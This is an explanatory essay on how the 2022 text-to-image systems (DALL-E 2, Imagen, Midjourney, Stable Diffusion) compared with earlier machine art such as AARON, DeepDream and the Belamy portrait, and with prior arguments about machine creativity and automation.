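# The 2022 leap in text-to-image AI and how far it exceeded expectations

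## Text-to-image generation and the releases of 2021 and 2022

A text-to-image model is a computer program that produces a new picture from a written description, called a prompt. When the San Francisco company OpenAI announced its DALL-E 2 model on 6 April 2022, *Move over, Photoshop* (Kahn, 2022), an article in the business magazine Fortune, showed a picture the model had produced from the prompt "a corgi on a beach". The picture was photorealistic, in the style of an old photograph. The model generated it using what it had learned from a very large collection of captioned images, rather than finding an existing photograph or pasting a dog onto some sand, as earlier programs did with clip art.

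DALL-E 2 was the first of four such systems to appear within five months. Google's Imagen followed in May, Midjourney (from a company of the same name) opened to the public in July, and the start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August. At their best, these programs made pictures that could pass for the work of photographers and illustrators.

To judge how far this exceeded expectations, we need to know what people expected and how good the pictures were. Some researchers, artists and commentators in 2020 and 2021 forecast what such programs would be able to do, and how soon. Others took something for granted, and their expectations have to be inferred from what they did. The pictures have to be compared with earlier ones to see how much they had improved, and examined for what they still got wrong. This requires separate evidence, because people's surprise depends on how much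 attention they were paying and what they saw coming, as well as on the size of the advance.

The 2022 systems are now old technology. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) described a generator that could make photorealistic pictures and reliably put text into them. By September 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) was reporting finer improvements, such as preserving details while a user edits a picture and getting infographics right.

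### GANs and diffusion models

Modern image generators are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers train a network by showing it examples and adjusting the numbers until its output improves, rather than by writing rules for drawing, say, a dog.

Most text-to-image research before 2021 used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which is two networks trained against each other. One generates pictures and the other learns to tell them from real ones, which trains the generator to produce more convincing pictures.

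A diffusion model learns to remove random noise that its trainers have added to pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. The New York Times' *We Need to Talk About How Good A.I. Is Getting* (2022) described this in lay terms as repeatedly refining a random set of pixels until it matches the text. DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion are all diffusion models. Midjourney had published nothing about its methods when it opened to the public.

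One important system, the original DALL-E, fits neither description. OpenAI announced it in January 2021 as a relative of GPT-3, the company's 2020 text generator, which writes by predicting one piece of text after another. DALL-E generated pictures in the same way. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021), it read up to 256 pieces of caption and then predicted 1,024 pieces of image, one for each cell of a 32-by-32 grid. A separate component was trained to convert between these image pieces and a picture of 256 by 256 pixels.

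### What text-to-image research could do by 2020

In 2015 researchers at the University of Toronto built alignDRAW, usually counted as the first modern text-to-image model. It could attempt a prompt such as "a stop sign is flying in blue skies", which no photograph in its training data would have shown, but its pictures were only 32 by 32 pixels, about the size of a desktop icon. A year later Scott Reed and colleagues used GANs to generate images from text. Their system drew plausible birds and flowers when trained on collections of only birds or only flowers. When it was trained on a broader mix of subjects, its pictures looked encouraging from a distance but were incoherent in detail.

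COCO, a collection of roughly 123,000 photographs of everyday scenes, each with five human-written captions, provided the broader mix. It became the standard test, so researchers in these years mostly asked for kitchens, giraffes, buses and people playing sport, and few asked for anything in the style of a particular painter. Successive GANs raised the resolution by generating a small picture and enlarging it in stages, or matched particular words in the caption to particular regions of the image.

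A model from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, shows where this had led by September 2020. In *X-LXMERT*, Cho, Lu, Schwenk and colleagues (2020) started with LXMERT, an existing program that answered questions about photographs, and tried to make it generate images from text. The results were unrecognisable, because LXMERT represented each region of a picture as a set of continuous measurements, and errors built up when it had to predict all of them from a caption alone.

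The main repair in X-LXMERT was to give the model a fixed visual vocabulary. Instead of estimating exact measurements for a patch of image, the model chooses the nearest entry from a list, much as a language model chooses a word. The researchers also trained it with anything from none to all of the picture hidden, since drawing from a caption means starting with all of it hidden. The model starts from a blank grid and fills it in over several rounds, each time revising the cells it predicted with the least confidence. A GAN-style generator then turns the grid into a picture. According to the Allen Institute for AI's project page, *X-LXMERT*, the grid was only eight cells by eight, which leaves little room for a face or a hand.

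X-LXMERT was meant to handle prompts such as "Three people play video games on a couch", and by the standards of the time it did so well. Cho and colleagues showed crowd workers 5,000 pairs of pictures, each with one from X-LXMERT and one from DM-GAN, a leading GAN of 2019. The workers thought X-LXMERT's picture fitted the caption better in 52% of cases and DM-GAN's in 37%, and the rest were ties. They found X-LXMERT's picture more realistic in 50% of cases and DM-GAN's in 36%.

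Those figures compare one 2020-era system with another. A second test in the same paper comes closer to an absolute measure. People saw a picture and its caption with one word blanked out, and had to supply the word. They scored 0.73 with real photographs and 0.49 with pictures from either X-LXMERT or DM-GAN. With the unrepaired LXMERT, whose pictures showed almost nothing, they still scored 0.27, presumably because people can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. By this measure, the better systems of 2020 had come about half way from a useless picture to a photograph, though the test measured only how well a picture conveyed one word of its caption, not whether people would want to look at it.

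Karen Hao wrote in MIT Technology Review that the model's pictures "aren't exactly realistic" and compared them to a child's stick figure, with the right concepts crudely drawn (quoted in Hot Air's *These weird, unsettling photos show that AI is getting smarter*, 2020). Hao meant this partly as praise, since the research was testing whether a program could connect words with visual ideas at all. People preferred the model to one of the best GANs available, yet the paper on it still said that making images from text "continues to be challenging". Anyone judging the technology in the autumn of 2020 was judging it by pictures like these.

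### The releases, and who could use them

Five releases matter for what followed. The dates are close together, but the terms of access were very different.

| Date | System | Maker | Who could use it at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January 2021 | DALL-E | OpenAI | Nobody outside the company |
| 6 April 2022 | DALL-E 2 | OpenAI | About 200 invited testers |
| May 2022 | Imagen | Google Research | Nobody outside the company |
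| 12 July 2022 | Midjourney (open beta) | Midjourney | Anyone with an account on Discord, a chat service |
| 22 August 2022 | Stable Diffusion | Researchers at Runway and LMU Munich, with Stability AI | Anyone who downloaded the model |

DALL-E came fifteen months before the rest. Axios' *A new AI model draws images from text* (2021) quoted Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that it could "take any text and make an image out of it", beside a picture of a baby daikon radish in a tutu walking a dog. OpenAI did not let the public generate their own pictures, but it published a page of examples and explained how it chose them. DALL-E produced 512 pictures for each caption. CLIP, a second new model that scores how well a caption fits a picture, ranked them, and the page displayed the top 32. No one hand-picked the pictures, apart from thumbnails and a few standalone images, but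 readers could see only the sixteenth of the output that CLIP ranked highest. OpenAI did release CLIP, and hobbyists spent much of 2021 building rougher generators around it.

OpenAI gave outsiders access to DALL-E 2 gradually. The first group was 200 artists, researchers and "trusted users", according to a chronology the company published in September 2022 (OpenAI, 2022). From 18 May it added up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list, according to *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022), which also says that OpenAI had asked early users not to share photorealistic pictures containing faces. This precaution against harm also meant that the pictures in circulation that spring were not a fair sample of what the model could do or of what it got wrong. On 20 July the company began inviting a million people from the list, who got a monthly allowance of free pictures and could buy 115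 further requests for $15 (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). The waiting list lasted until September, so for most of the period in which people were forming opinions about DALL-E 2, most of them had never used it.

Imagen was even more closed. Google Research's project page, *Imagen*, let visitors assemble a prompt from a fixed menu (such as a raccoon or a Persian cat in a cowboy hat, playing a guitar on a beach) and browse samples that the team had selected. Google released neither the code nor a public demonstration, citing the risk of misuse and problems with the training data. The team had taken the data largely from the web with limited filtering, and knew that part of it contained pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. The team also found that Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes, and that its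 pictures of people were less convincing than its other pictures. Google reported that human raters preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2, but outsiders could not repeat the comparison with their own prompts.

Midjourney was the first of the four 2022 systems to let anyone join. David Holz, who ran the company, told its Discord members on a Monday night in July that it would try opening to everyone for 24 hours, though he didn't know whether the servers would cope. The trial became a permanent open beta. Midjourney announced this on 12 July; Vice's *Inside Midjourney, The Generative Art AI That Rivals DALL-E* puts the opening a day later. Users typed a prompt into the chat and watched a bot post the pictures as they took shape. After a limited number of free pictures, the bot asked them to subscribe, starting at $10 a month for 200 images. Vice's reporter found the system especially good at fantasy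 and science-fiction scenery with dramatic lighting, which video-game studios pay concept artists to paint.

Stable Diffusion went further, because its makers gave away the model itself. Patrick Esser of the software company Runway and Robin Rombach of the German university LMU Munich led the work, building on their own earlier research. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* also credits its own team and two online research communities, EleutherAI and LAION. Researchers got access first, and on 22 August Stability AI published the weights, the learned numbers that make up a finished model, and the code to run them.

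Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* lists a requirement of 6.9 gigabytes of graphics card memory, which a good gaming computer could provide. The licence allowed commercial use, and the package included a filter for unwanted images that was on by default but had settings users could change. A week later, in the blog post *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, the programmer Willison (2022) compared the model with DALL-E and saw one crucial difference: "they released the whole thing". A sceptic with a suitable graphics card could now run hundreds of prompts at home, keep every result and count the failures. In 2021 only people inside OpenAI could test DALL-E this way, and Google had not yet opened Imagen to such testing by outsiders.

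## Machine art before 2021: AARON, DeepDream and the Christie's portrait

Few people outside computer science looked at pictures from X-LXMERT or the GANs it competed with. People with a view on machine-made pictures in 2020 had more likely formed it from art, through a museum visit, a strange image shared on social media or a news story about an auction. AARON, a program that the painter Harold Cohen developed from around 1970 until his death in 2016, drew using rules he wrote by hand. DeepDream, which Google published in 2015, altered photographs using a network trained to recognise objects. *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait that Christie's sold in 2018, came from a GAN trained on old paintings.

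None of these systems took a prompt, so the relevant questions are who chose the subject of each picture, whether a user could get a specific image by other means, and how varied the results were.

### AARON

Cohen had already represented Britain at the Venice Biennale when he took a visiting post at the University of California, San Diego, in 1968 and encountered his first computer. He had been worrying that his inventiveness would run out. In his 2007 essay *Forty-Five Years Later…*, he recalled wanting a set of rules by which paintings could "paint themselves".

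The earliest versions of AARON could distinguish little more than open shapes from closed ones, and figures from their backgrounds. According to the Whitney Museum's *Harold Cohen*, a guide to its 2024 exhibition, the program combined fixed rules with random events. It also checked each new line against what was already on the paper, which gave the drawings a freehand look that people didn't associate with computers. These drawings suggested objects without depicting any. AARON began drawing people and plants in the mid-1980s, once Cohen had written down enough about how both are put together.

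Cohen (1988), *How to Draw Three People in a Botanical Garden*, and Cohen (1994), *The Further Exploits of AARON, Painter*, explain how AARON's rules produced a person. The program started from stored facts, such as that a person has a head, a torso, two arms and two legs. It picked a type of scene, which could call for zero to four people, and chose at random wherever the drawing so far gave no reason to prefer one option. For each figure, it then chose the proportions and a posture, within limits on how far each joint could bend. Posture depended mostly on where the torso's centre of gravity lay relative to the feet, and placing it ahead of the feet made the figure seem to move.

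In versions from 1988, AARON represented the body as a set of points in three dimensions, which Cohen had measured from medical illustrations of the skeleton. The program projected the points onto a flat picture and joined them into a rough core for each part of the body. Then it drew an outline around the core, close to it for a hand and further out for a thigh. Cohen got this idea from small children, who scribble and then draw a line around the scribble.

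AARON never erased anything, so it had to draw the nearest things first, and it needed rules to work out what was nearest. In Cohen's simplified example, the left wrist is closer to the viewer than the left elbow, and the elbow is closer than the shoulder. If the wrist is also to the right of the left shoulder and no higher than the right shoulder, the arm must hide part of the torso, so the program draws the arm first. Other rules dealt with bodies facing sideways or a hand crossing the opposite arm. In early scenes, people kept standing on each other's feet until Cohen made the program keep a floor plan. By 1988 AARON had about 14,000 lines of code, and a drawing took about an hour of computing time.

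AARON composed each scene, but only from subjects Cohen had taught it. Nobody could request a picture because, Cohen wrote, the program had no mechanism "through which it could take instructions". The nearest thing to a request came in 1992, when a friend wanted a cover for a book honouring the poet Jerome Rothenberg and Cohen wondered whether AARON could produce a likeness. It did so after Cohen spent almost two months extending its data on heads and faces from a few dozen points to several hundred.

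Its range was small in other ways. Drawing an outline around a core works well for limbs and heads, but a box also needs edges inside its outline, so in 1988 AARON couldn't draw cube-like objects at all. Colour took longer. Cohen was colouring the drawings himself in 1986, when he began to think that the program ought to do it, but he couldn't put what he knew about colour into words. He made progress only after deciding to control brightness first and hue second, and by the end of 1992 he judged AARON a "modestly able colorist" on the screen. Getting it to fill shapes with a simulated brush then took most of a year, when he had expected two or three weeks. Anyone who followed AARON would have seen machine art improve only as fast as one expert could put his knowledge into a program.

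By 2007 Cohen could leave the program running overnight and find a hundred new pictures in the morning, all of them good in his opinion and some "much better than good". But it couldn't select which ones to print or move on to a new kind of art.

This was why Cohen doubted that AARON should be called creative. His son Paul, a computer scientist, collected his statements on the question for the online magazine Right Click Save. In 1976 Cohen wrote that if we judge creativity by the number of original images, "then clearly the machine is extremely creative", and that it far outproduced him. But he thought human art involved continually developing one's picture of the world, whereas AARON only made legal moves in a game whose rules it couldn't change. By 1999 his test for creativity was whether a program could change its own criteria for what to make, not just its code.

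*Mind, Machine, and Creativity* (Sundararajan, 2013) quotes a presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, in which the speaker rated AARON's artistic talent and creativity above what most people would claim for themselves. Cohen was more cautious. In 2010 he would grant only that his dialogue with AARON was a small example of machine creativity, which attributed the creativity to their interaction. In 1994 he had made a claim that has held up: AARON proved that machines could do some of the things people had assumed required thought, but it did not prove that machines think.

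Museums have shown AARON again since the 2022 systems made it topical. At the Whitney exhibition, modern versions of Cohen's drawing machines drew in the gallery using code reconstructed from his notebooks. The museum contrasted his if-then rules with DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which learn associations between images and text. Tate Modern included Cohen in *Electric Dreams*, a survey of art and technology before the internet that ran from November 2024 to June 2025. The survey placed AARON among the computer art of the 1960s and 1970s, with a 1979 drawing and, as Apollo's *High tech before big tech* reported, a massive canvas of painted enlargements.

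### DeepDream

DeepDream began as an attempt to find out what a neural network had learned. In *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started with networks of 10 to 30 layers that sort pictures into categories. The first might respond to edges and corners, the middle ones to shapes such as a leaf or a door, and the last few to whole objects such as buildings.

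The Google team adjusted the picture, whereas training adjusts the network. To see what the network had learned about bananas, they started with random noise and gradually changed the pixels to make the network respond more strongly to "banana". This didn't work well until they required neighbouring pixels to be related, as they are in real photographs. Recognisable bananas then appeared. The method could also expose the network's mistakes. Pictures of dumbbells had muscular arms attached, perhaps because the network had never been shown a dumbbell without someone lifting it.

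The famous images come from a variation in which nobody names an object:

1. Feed in a photograph and pick one layer of the network.
2. Measure what that layer responds to in the photograph, however weakly.
3. Change the pixels so that the response gets stronger.
4. Feed the altered picture back in and repeat.

If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the first round makes it more bird-like. The network then responds more strongly in the next round, and eventually a detailed bird appears in the sky. Choosing an early layer produces strokes and simple ornament, while choosing a late one produces animals and buildings.

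The process can only amplify what the network has learned to detect, and the network in these examples had trained mostly on pictures of animals. The released code used one trained on ImageNet, whose 1,000 categories include about 120 breeds of dog. To tell a terrier from a spaniel, a network must be very sensitive to snouts, fur and faces. Eyes help it recognize almost any animal, and many dark round spots look a little like eyes, which is probably enough to start the loop. The dogs came from the training data. When the team used a network trained on photographs of places, and started from pure noise, it got fantastical architecture.

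Google released the DeepDream code in July 2015, and its use grew into what Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) called "a small art movement". In *Deepdream prototypes* (2015), the artist Gene Kogan made animations by repeatedly zooming into the output and switching between layers of the network. Some layers produced chalice-like bowls instead of the "puppy slugs" that had become the method's trademark.

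A DeepDream user had more control over the image than a viewer of AARON. They chose the photograph and the layer, and with the banana method they could choose a category that the network had been trained to recognise. They couldn't ask for a scene, or for one object doing something to another. The results looked much alike whatever the photograph, because the method, as *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (Thakur, Li and Stamp, 2026) notes, was limited to features learned for classification. Neural style transfer, another technique of those years, could give a photograph the textures and colours of a Van Gogh. It became popular as a filter, but it also needed an existing picture.

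Mordvintsev and his colleagues concluded that networks trained only to tell pictures apart contain "quite a bit of the information needed to generate images too". They wondered whether artists might use such networks to remix visual ideas.

### Edmond de Belamy and the 2017 Rutgers experiment

On 25 October 2018, Christie's in New York offered a gilt-framed portrait of a stout man in a dark coat. Hyperallergic's *Christie's Sells "AI-Generated" Art for $432,500 As Controversy Swirls* gives the estimate as $7,000 to $10,000. Bidding ended at $350,000 after more than six minutes, according to Artnet News. Fees brought the price to $432,500, over 43 times the top estimate.

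Three young Frenchmen who called themselves Obvious had made it. One of them, Hugo Caselles-Dupré, explained the method in an article by Christie's, *Obvious and the interface between art and artificial intelligence*. They trained a GAN on 15,000 portraits from the 14th to the 20th century. In place of a signature, the picture carried the formula for the contest between the GAN's two networks, the generator and the discriminator:

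min_G max_D  E_x[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real portrait, z is a set of random numbers, and G(z) is the picture the generator makes from those numbers. D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a picture is real, and E means the average over many examples. Training adjusts the discriminator to make the total as large as possible and the generator to make it as small as possible. Once Obvious had chosen the training pictures, only z varied from one portrait to the next. A user could draw new random numbers but couldn't ask for a woman in a red hat, because the formula has no term for a request.

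The group chose portraits after trying nudes, landscapes and the works of famous painters. They thought portraits would best make their point that "algorithms are able to emulate creativity". They published eleven images as a series and gave the sitters a family tree.

The portrait was not competent by ordinary standards. The 2018 news report *Algorithm art fetches $432,500 at NY auction* described a fuzzy face in a seemingly unfinished picture. Parts of the canvas were blank, and the composition sat too far up and to the left. Caselles-Dupré said the distortion was "an attribute of the model". The discriminator looked for features such as a face and shoulders, and it was still easier to fool than a human eye.

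A dispute over the code had started before the sale. Much of the code came from Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist and programmer who had put his work online under an open-source licence. The London Review of Books reported that Caselles-Dupré had repeatedly asked Barrat for help and changes in late 2017 without mentioning plans to sell the results. Obvious responded by publishing a message in which it had asked permission to use the code. According to Fortune (2018), Barrat replied that the group had left out his later request for credit. Caselles-Dupré admitted the borrowing but said the group had adapted the code to its own taste. The licence allowed reuse, so the dispute was mostly about credit and candour.

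The blog Artnome (2018), which interviewed Caselles-Dupré at length, reported that many people who made art with neural networks also despised Obvious for making false claims about what AI could do. It asked why the group had implied that machines were doing all the work "when they knew it wasn't true". In The Art Newspaper, the critic Ben Luke (2018) called the picture "an epically dumb work of art" and a contender for the most boring of the year. The price is poor evidence of quality, because bidders were buying the first work of its kind at a major auction house, and the people best placed to judge it as art or as engineering were unimpressed.

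Better evidence about how machine-made pictures looked to ordinary viewers came from Ahmed Elgammal's laboratory at Rutgers University in New Jersey. In 2017 the laboratory built a system it called a creative adversarial network, or CAN. An ordinary GAN improves by imitating its training pictures, so it is poorly suited to making anything new. Elgammal's group trained the discriminator on paintings from many periods, both to judge whether a picture was art and to assign it to a known style. The generator scored well when the discriminator accepted its picture as art but couldn't match it to a known style.

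The group then mixed the output with pictures by human artists and asked people whether a person or a machine had made each one. They also asked less direct questions, such as how inspiring people found each picture. Elgammal told Christie's that there was "very little difference" in the responses, and that some people found the machine's pictures more inspiring.

This was a real success, but the task was easier because most of the CAN's pictures were abstract and didn't need convincing faces. Elgammal thought the algorithm had learned the direction of art history, which moved away from figures in the 20th century. A more mundane explanation fits just as well, which is that a vague arrangement of shapes can easily look like a painting without belonging to a particular style. Either way, people's inability to identify the abstracts as machine-made was little evidence of whether the CAN could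 paint a convincing hand. Like the Belamy GAN, it also gave users no way to request a particular subject.

### What people had learned to expect

By 2020, machine art had a recognizable look, with smeared faces or too many eyes, and people who liked it often liked it for being strange. Researchers knew of exceptions such as StyleGAN, from the chip company Nvidia, and BigGAN, from Google's DeepMind. Both produced sharp, high-resolution pictures, and StyleGAN gave some control over pose, lighting and facial features. An informed person could have seen photorealistic faces of people who didn't exist, but would have had less reason to think that the same program could also draw a teapot, a street in the rain and a cartoon.

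Each system seemed limited to a narrow range of images. Paul Cohen describes the output of such programs as an endless stream of original works with "a strong family resemblance", and says that getting a new family means changing the system. For AARON this meant months of programming. Obvious would have had to collect thousands of different paintings and train again, and DeepDream would have needed a network trained on something other than animals. Thakur and colleagues add that a GAN's generator can get stuck producing a limited variety of pictures that fool the discriminator. Judging from these systems, building a program that could draw almost anything seemed to require a great many separate projects.

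Each work also had an artist, or someone claiming to be one. Cohen wrote the rules and chose what to exhibit. Kogan picked the layers. When Christie's asked who had made the Belamy portrait, Caselles-Dupré said that if the artist is whoever creates the image, it was the machine, but if the artist is "the one that holds the vision", it was Obvious. Elgammal compared the process to conceptual art, with a human asking questions and a machine answering, and expected AI to become "a new medium for art". That forecast was optimistic in 2018, but it was about artists, not people with no training in art or programming who want a picture of a particular thing the same day.

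## Arguments that machines could not be creative, or would be last of all

Before 2022, people who doubted that machines could be creative often treated two separate questions as one. The first is who deserves credit for a picture, which Christie's raised when it asked who had made the Belamy portrait. The second, more practical question is whether a program can supply a picture that someone needs, such as a lighthouse for a magazine.

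The conceptual claim that nothing a machine makes counts as creative, or as art, however good it looks, is separate from the prediction that machines will take over creative work after most other kinds of work.

The history of photography shows that the conceptual claim, even if true, doesn't protect anyone's job. Aaron Hertzmann's *Can Computers Create Art?* (2018) describes how early photographs took over much of the trade in portraits and, by 1850, the trade in tourists' pictures of Roman ruins. In 1863 the painter and photographer Henri Le Secq wrote that photography had "killed portraiture especially, once the livelihood of the artist". Critics argued for decades about whether a photograph could be art, and no American art museum held a photography exhibition until 1910, but portrait painters would have lost their customers whichever side was right.

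Machines might be capable of real creativity even if it is one of the hardest abilities for engineers to build, so the predictive claim can be true while the conceptual claim is false. The Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne took roughly this position in *The Future of Employment* (2013). They thought a computer could be creative in principle, but that jobs needing a lot of creativity would probably escape automation for decades.

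An imaginary case helps test the conceptual arguments. A stranger shows you a thousand varied, skilled pictures. You admire some, dislike others, and assume that people made them all. Then the stranger tells you that a program made every one. The arguments differ on which of your judgments, if any, you should now withdraw.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The oldest of these arguments concerns the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but not built. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace, in *Notes by the Translator*, warned against exaggerated ideas of what it could do. The Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", she wrote, and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Her objection has three steps, though she left the second unstated:

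1. The Engine does only what people know how to order it to do.
2. Originating something means doing more than carrying out such orders.
3. So the Engine originates nothing.

Lovelace still suggested, in the same notes, that the Engine might compose music of any complexity if someone could express the rules of harmony in a form it could work on. She therefore accepted a version of the conceptual claim without suggesting that composers were safe from automation.

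The argument depends on what it means to "know how to order" a machine to do something. It could mean knowing every operation the machine will carry out, or knowing how to do the task itself. Harold Cohen knew both when he wrote the rules for hiding a torso behind an arm in pictures by AARON, his drawing program. Someone who programs a machine to learn from examples may know only the operations.

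Alan Turing, the British mathematician and computing pioneer, replied to Lovelace in 1950. He conceded that the evidence available to her gave no reason to think that the Engine could originate anything, but argued that this did not rule out a machine that could. He added that the Engine was a universal computer, so if any step-by-step machine could originate something, the Engine could imitate that machine, given the right program and enough speed and storage.

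Turing also considered looser versions of the objection. Some people say that a machine can never do anything really new, and he replied that nobody can be certain their own original work didn't grow out of what a teacher taught them. Others say that a machine can never surprise us, but Turing said that machines often surprised him, usually because he had done his calculations in a hurry. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-digit number and returned another, and he defied anyone to work out from its outputs what it would return for a number they hadn't tried.

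However, surprising people is weak evidence of creativity. Hertzmann points to the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed pattern produced by repeating one short formula. It astonished people and is often beautiful, but nobody calls the formula an artist. Turing expected his critics to respond that any creative act was in the mind of the person who felt surprised.

Turing gave a better reply in a passage on learning machines. He proposed programming something like a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. The teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside it. Lovelace's argument starts from the view that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do, and Turing wrote that this view "appears strange" for a machine like this.

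Applying her objection to the stranger's thousand pictures requires asking how the program worked. If someone wrote rules for each subject, as Cohen did, the programmer deserves the admiration rather than the program. If the program learned from examples, perhaps nobody knows how it arrived at picture 412, in which case the first step fails.

There are two ways to defend the objection. One is that the originality belongs to whoever made the examples. This is partly right, but the same is true to some extent of anyone who studied other people's work at art school. The other is that a computer following fixed operations can't originate anything, even if nobody understands the result. This needs further argument, because a brain may follow fixed laws too. Turing distinguished rules of conduct, such as stopping at red lights, from the laws of nature that govern a body. People have no complete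 set of rules for conduct, but it doesn't follow that no laws govern what they do.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Lovelace and Turing treated origination as one thing. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, in *Creativity and artificial intelligence* (1998), divided creativity into three kinds and thought AI techniques could produce new ideas through each.

Combining means putting familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as in the first DALL-E's picture of a baby daikon radish in a tutu. Exploring means finding out what an existing style or set of rules allows, as AARON did within the rules Cohen gave it. Transforming means changing the rules so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. The composer Arnold Schoenberg did this in the early 20th century when he abandoned the convention that a piece of music should centre on one note.

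*Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) describes creativity as an aspect of normal human intelligence rather than a special gift of a tiny elite. Boden considered whether computers could "really" be creative a philosophical question with no clear answer, and did not hold the conceptual claim that they could not be. Her three kinds of creativity let us ask more precisely which kind a given set of pictures is evidence for.

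The stranger's pictures would be good evidence of exploring. They might also show combining, depending on who had the idea. If somebody typed in a request for a radish in a tutu, that person made the combination, and the program's smaller task was to work out how a radish might wear one. Transforming would be much harder to establish. Even a thousand excellent pictures in familiar styles would not show it. If the style was unfamiliar, you would need to know which rules it broke and whether breaking them had opened up anything worth doing.

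Boden also predicted that AI would have less trouble generating new ideas than evaluating them. So it matters how many pictures the program made altogether. If it made a million and the stranger kept the best thousand, much of what impressed you was the stranger's taste. AARON, for example, couldn't choose which of its drawings to print. By January 2021 OpenAI had automated some of the choosing, using CLIP to select which of DALL-E's pictures to display. But CLIP selected them by how well they fit the caption, which is only one of the things that make a picture worth keeping.

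### Kelly on changing the standards

The philosopher Sean Dorrance Kelly defended the conceptual claim in MIT Technology Review's *A philosopher argues that an AI can't be an artist* (2019), an essay with the Belamy portrait at its head. His main example was Schoenberg, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The highest kind of creativity changes a community's standards for what is good.
2. We can credit someone with such a change only if we can interpret their work as expressing a vision of what the world should be.
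3. We can't interpret a work in this way if we know that it came from an arbitrary act or an algorithm.
4. So a machine can't be a genuinely creative artist.

Kelly conceded that programs could already write chorales in the style of Bach that fooled experts, and that some experts might come to think a machine's music better than Bach's. He thought it would be easy to build a machine that changed its own rules until its music was as strange to us as Schoenberg's was to Viennese audiences. He accepted that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was creative in an important sense, although Go has an objective measure of success and art doesn't. He also said that people might consider a machine a creative mathematician if it settled a major open problem.

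The third step is the weakest. Kelly supported it with the example of a monkey at a typewriter that happens to type out *Othello*. We wouldn't call the monkey a great playwright, because the play was an accident. But the stranger's program reliably makes skilled pictures by the thousand, so they can't be dismissed as accidents. That leaves Kelly's other reason, that algorithms are not moral agents and so have no vision of the good to express. Someone who accepted this before seeing the pictures could still accept it afterwards.

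However, the conclusion is narrower than the essay's title suggests. Kelly contrasted Schoenberg with Oscar Straus, a composer of operettas whom he treated as average, and said that Schoenberg's creativity was different in kind. Like Straus, most illustrators do good work by existing standards, and their clients don't want them to redefine art. Kelly's argument gives no reason why a machine couldn't do such work.

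Kelly also said his claim wasn't absolute, because it depended on the norms people allow to govern their culture. He thought people might one day attribute creativity to machines, but that they would lower themselves by doing so. This makes his argument partly a recommendation about how to treat machines, so no picture could refute it.

### Hertzmann on art as a social act

Hertzmann, who worked at Adobe's research laboratory and had written painting software, reached a similar conclusion from a simpler premise. He saw art as an interaction between social agents, meaning beings we consider worthy of empathy and ethical consideration. He argued that software isn't a social agent and so can't be an artist, just as people don't give gifts to their coffeemakers. In his view, the artist is whoever wrote or used the software. Hertzmann drew on a theory that art evolved because it helped people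 to attract mates, display status and strengthen groups, but he said his argument didn't depend on it.

In his essay, he considers a case very close to the stranger's pictures, an algorithm that produces a steady stream of varied, skilful work with few failures. He wrote that we might be tempted to call it an artist, but he suspected that we would be looking for signs of a conscious being behind the work, and that skill alone would never settle whether the algorithm was an artist. A child's drawing counts as art even if only the family wants to see it, while the Grand Canyon doesn't, though it is more impressive than most paintings.

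This seems right about how people would react. If you learned that a program made the pictures, you could still think they were well drawn, but you might stop wondering what their maker had wanted to tell you, or start wondering what the stranger had wanted to tell you. But "social agent" has no sharp boundary. Hertzmann pointed out that we have social relationships with pets, so an artist might not need human-level intelligence. He could imagine people accepting a toy doll as an artist if it painted pictures for its owner as part of a show of affection, but he thought it would be wrong to call the doll an artist because people would then wrongly credit it with feelings.

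He was optimistic about employment. He wrote that some tasks might disappear, but that they would generally be mechanical ones that needed little creativity. His optimism doesn't follow from his theory of art, because a client can buy a picture without wanting a social relationship with whoever or whatever made it.

### Creative work as a bottleneck to automation

The best-known version of the predictive claim came from Frey and Osborne's study of which of 702 American occupations computers could take over. They argued that, with enough data, it was already largely possible to automate almost any task that avoided three bottlenecks: perception and manipulation (such as handling irregular objects in a cluttered room), creative intelligence and social intelligence.

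They took their account of creative intelligence from Boden: a creative idea has to be both novel and valuable. They thought novelty was fairly easy, and mentioned AARON's thousands of drawings. The main obstacle was "stating our creative values sufficiently clearly that they can be encoded". Those values also vary between cultures and change over time, so people would disagree about the results even if someone stated the values clearly.

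To turn this into numbers, they and a group of machine-learning researchers picked 70 occupations that they felt sure about. They gave each a 1 if a computer could do every task, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They then took nine ratings for every occupation from O\*NET, a US government database. Three concerned dexterity and cramped workplaces, four concerned dealing with people, and two, "originality" and "fine arts", stood for creativity.

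A statistical model learned how the nine ratings related to the 70 labels. For each occupation it inferred a score, f, for how automatable the job was, and converted the score into a probability:

P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of zero gives a probability of one half, and higher scores bring it closer to one. The model put 47% of American employment in the high-risk group, with a probability above 0.7, and the authors thought computers might be able to do those jobs within a decade or two. Visual artists were near the low-risk end.

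| Occupation | Estimated probability of automation |
|---|---|
| Multimedia artists and animators | 0.015 |
| Photographers | 0.021 |
| Lawyers | 0.035 |
| Fine artists, including painters, sculptors and illustrators | 0.042 |
| Graphic designers | 0.082 |
| Plumbers | 0.35 |
| Computer programmers | 0.48 |
| City and intercity bus drivers | 0.67 |

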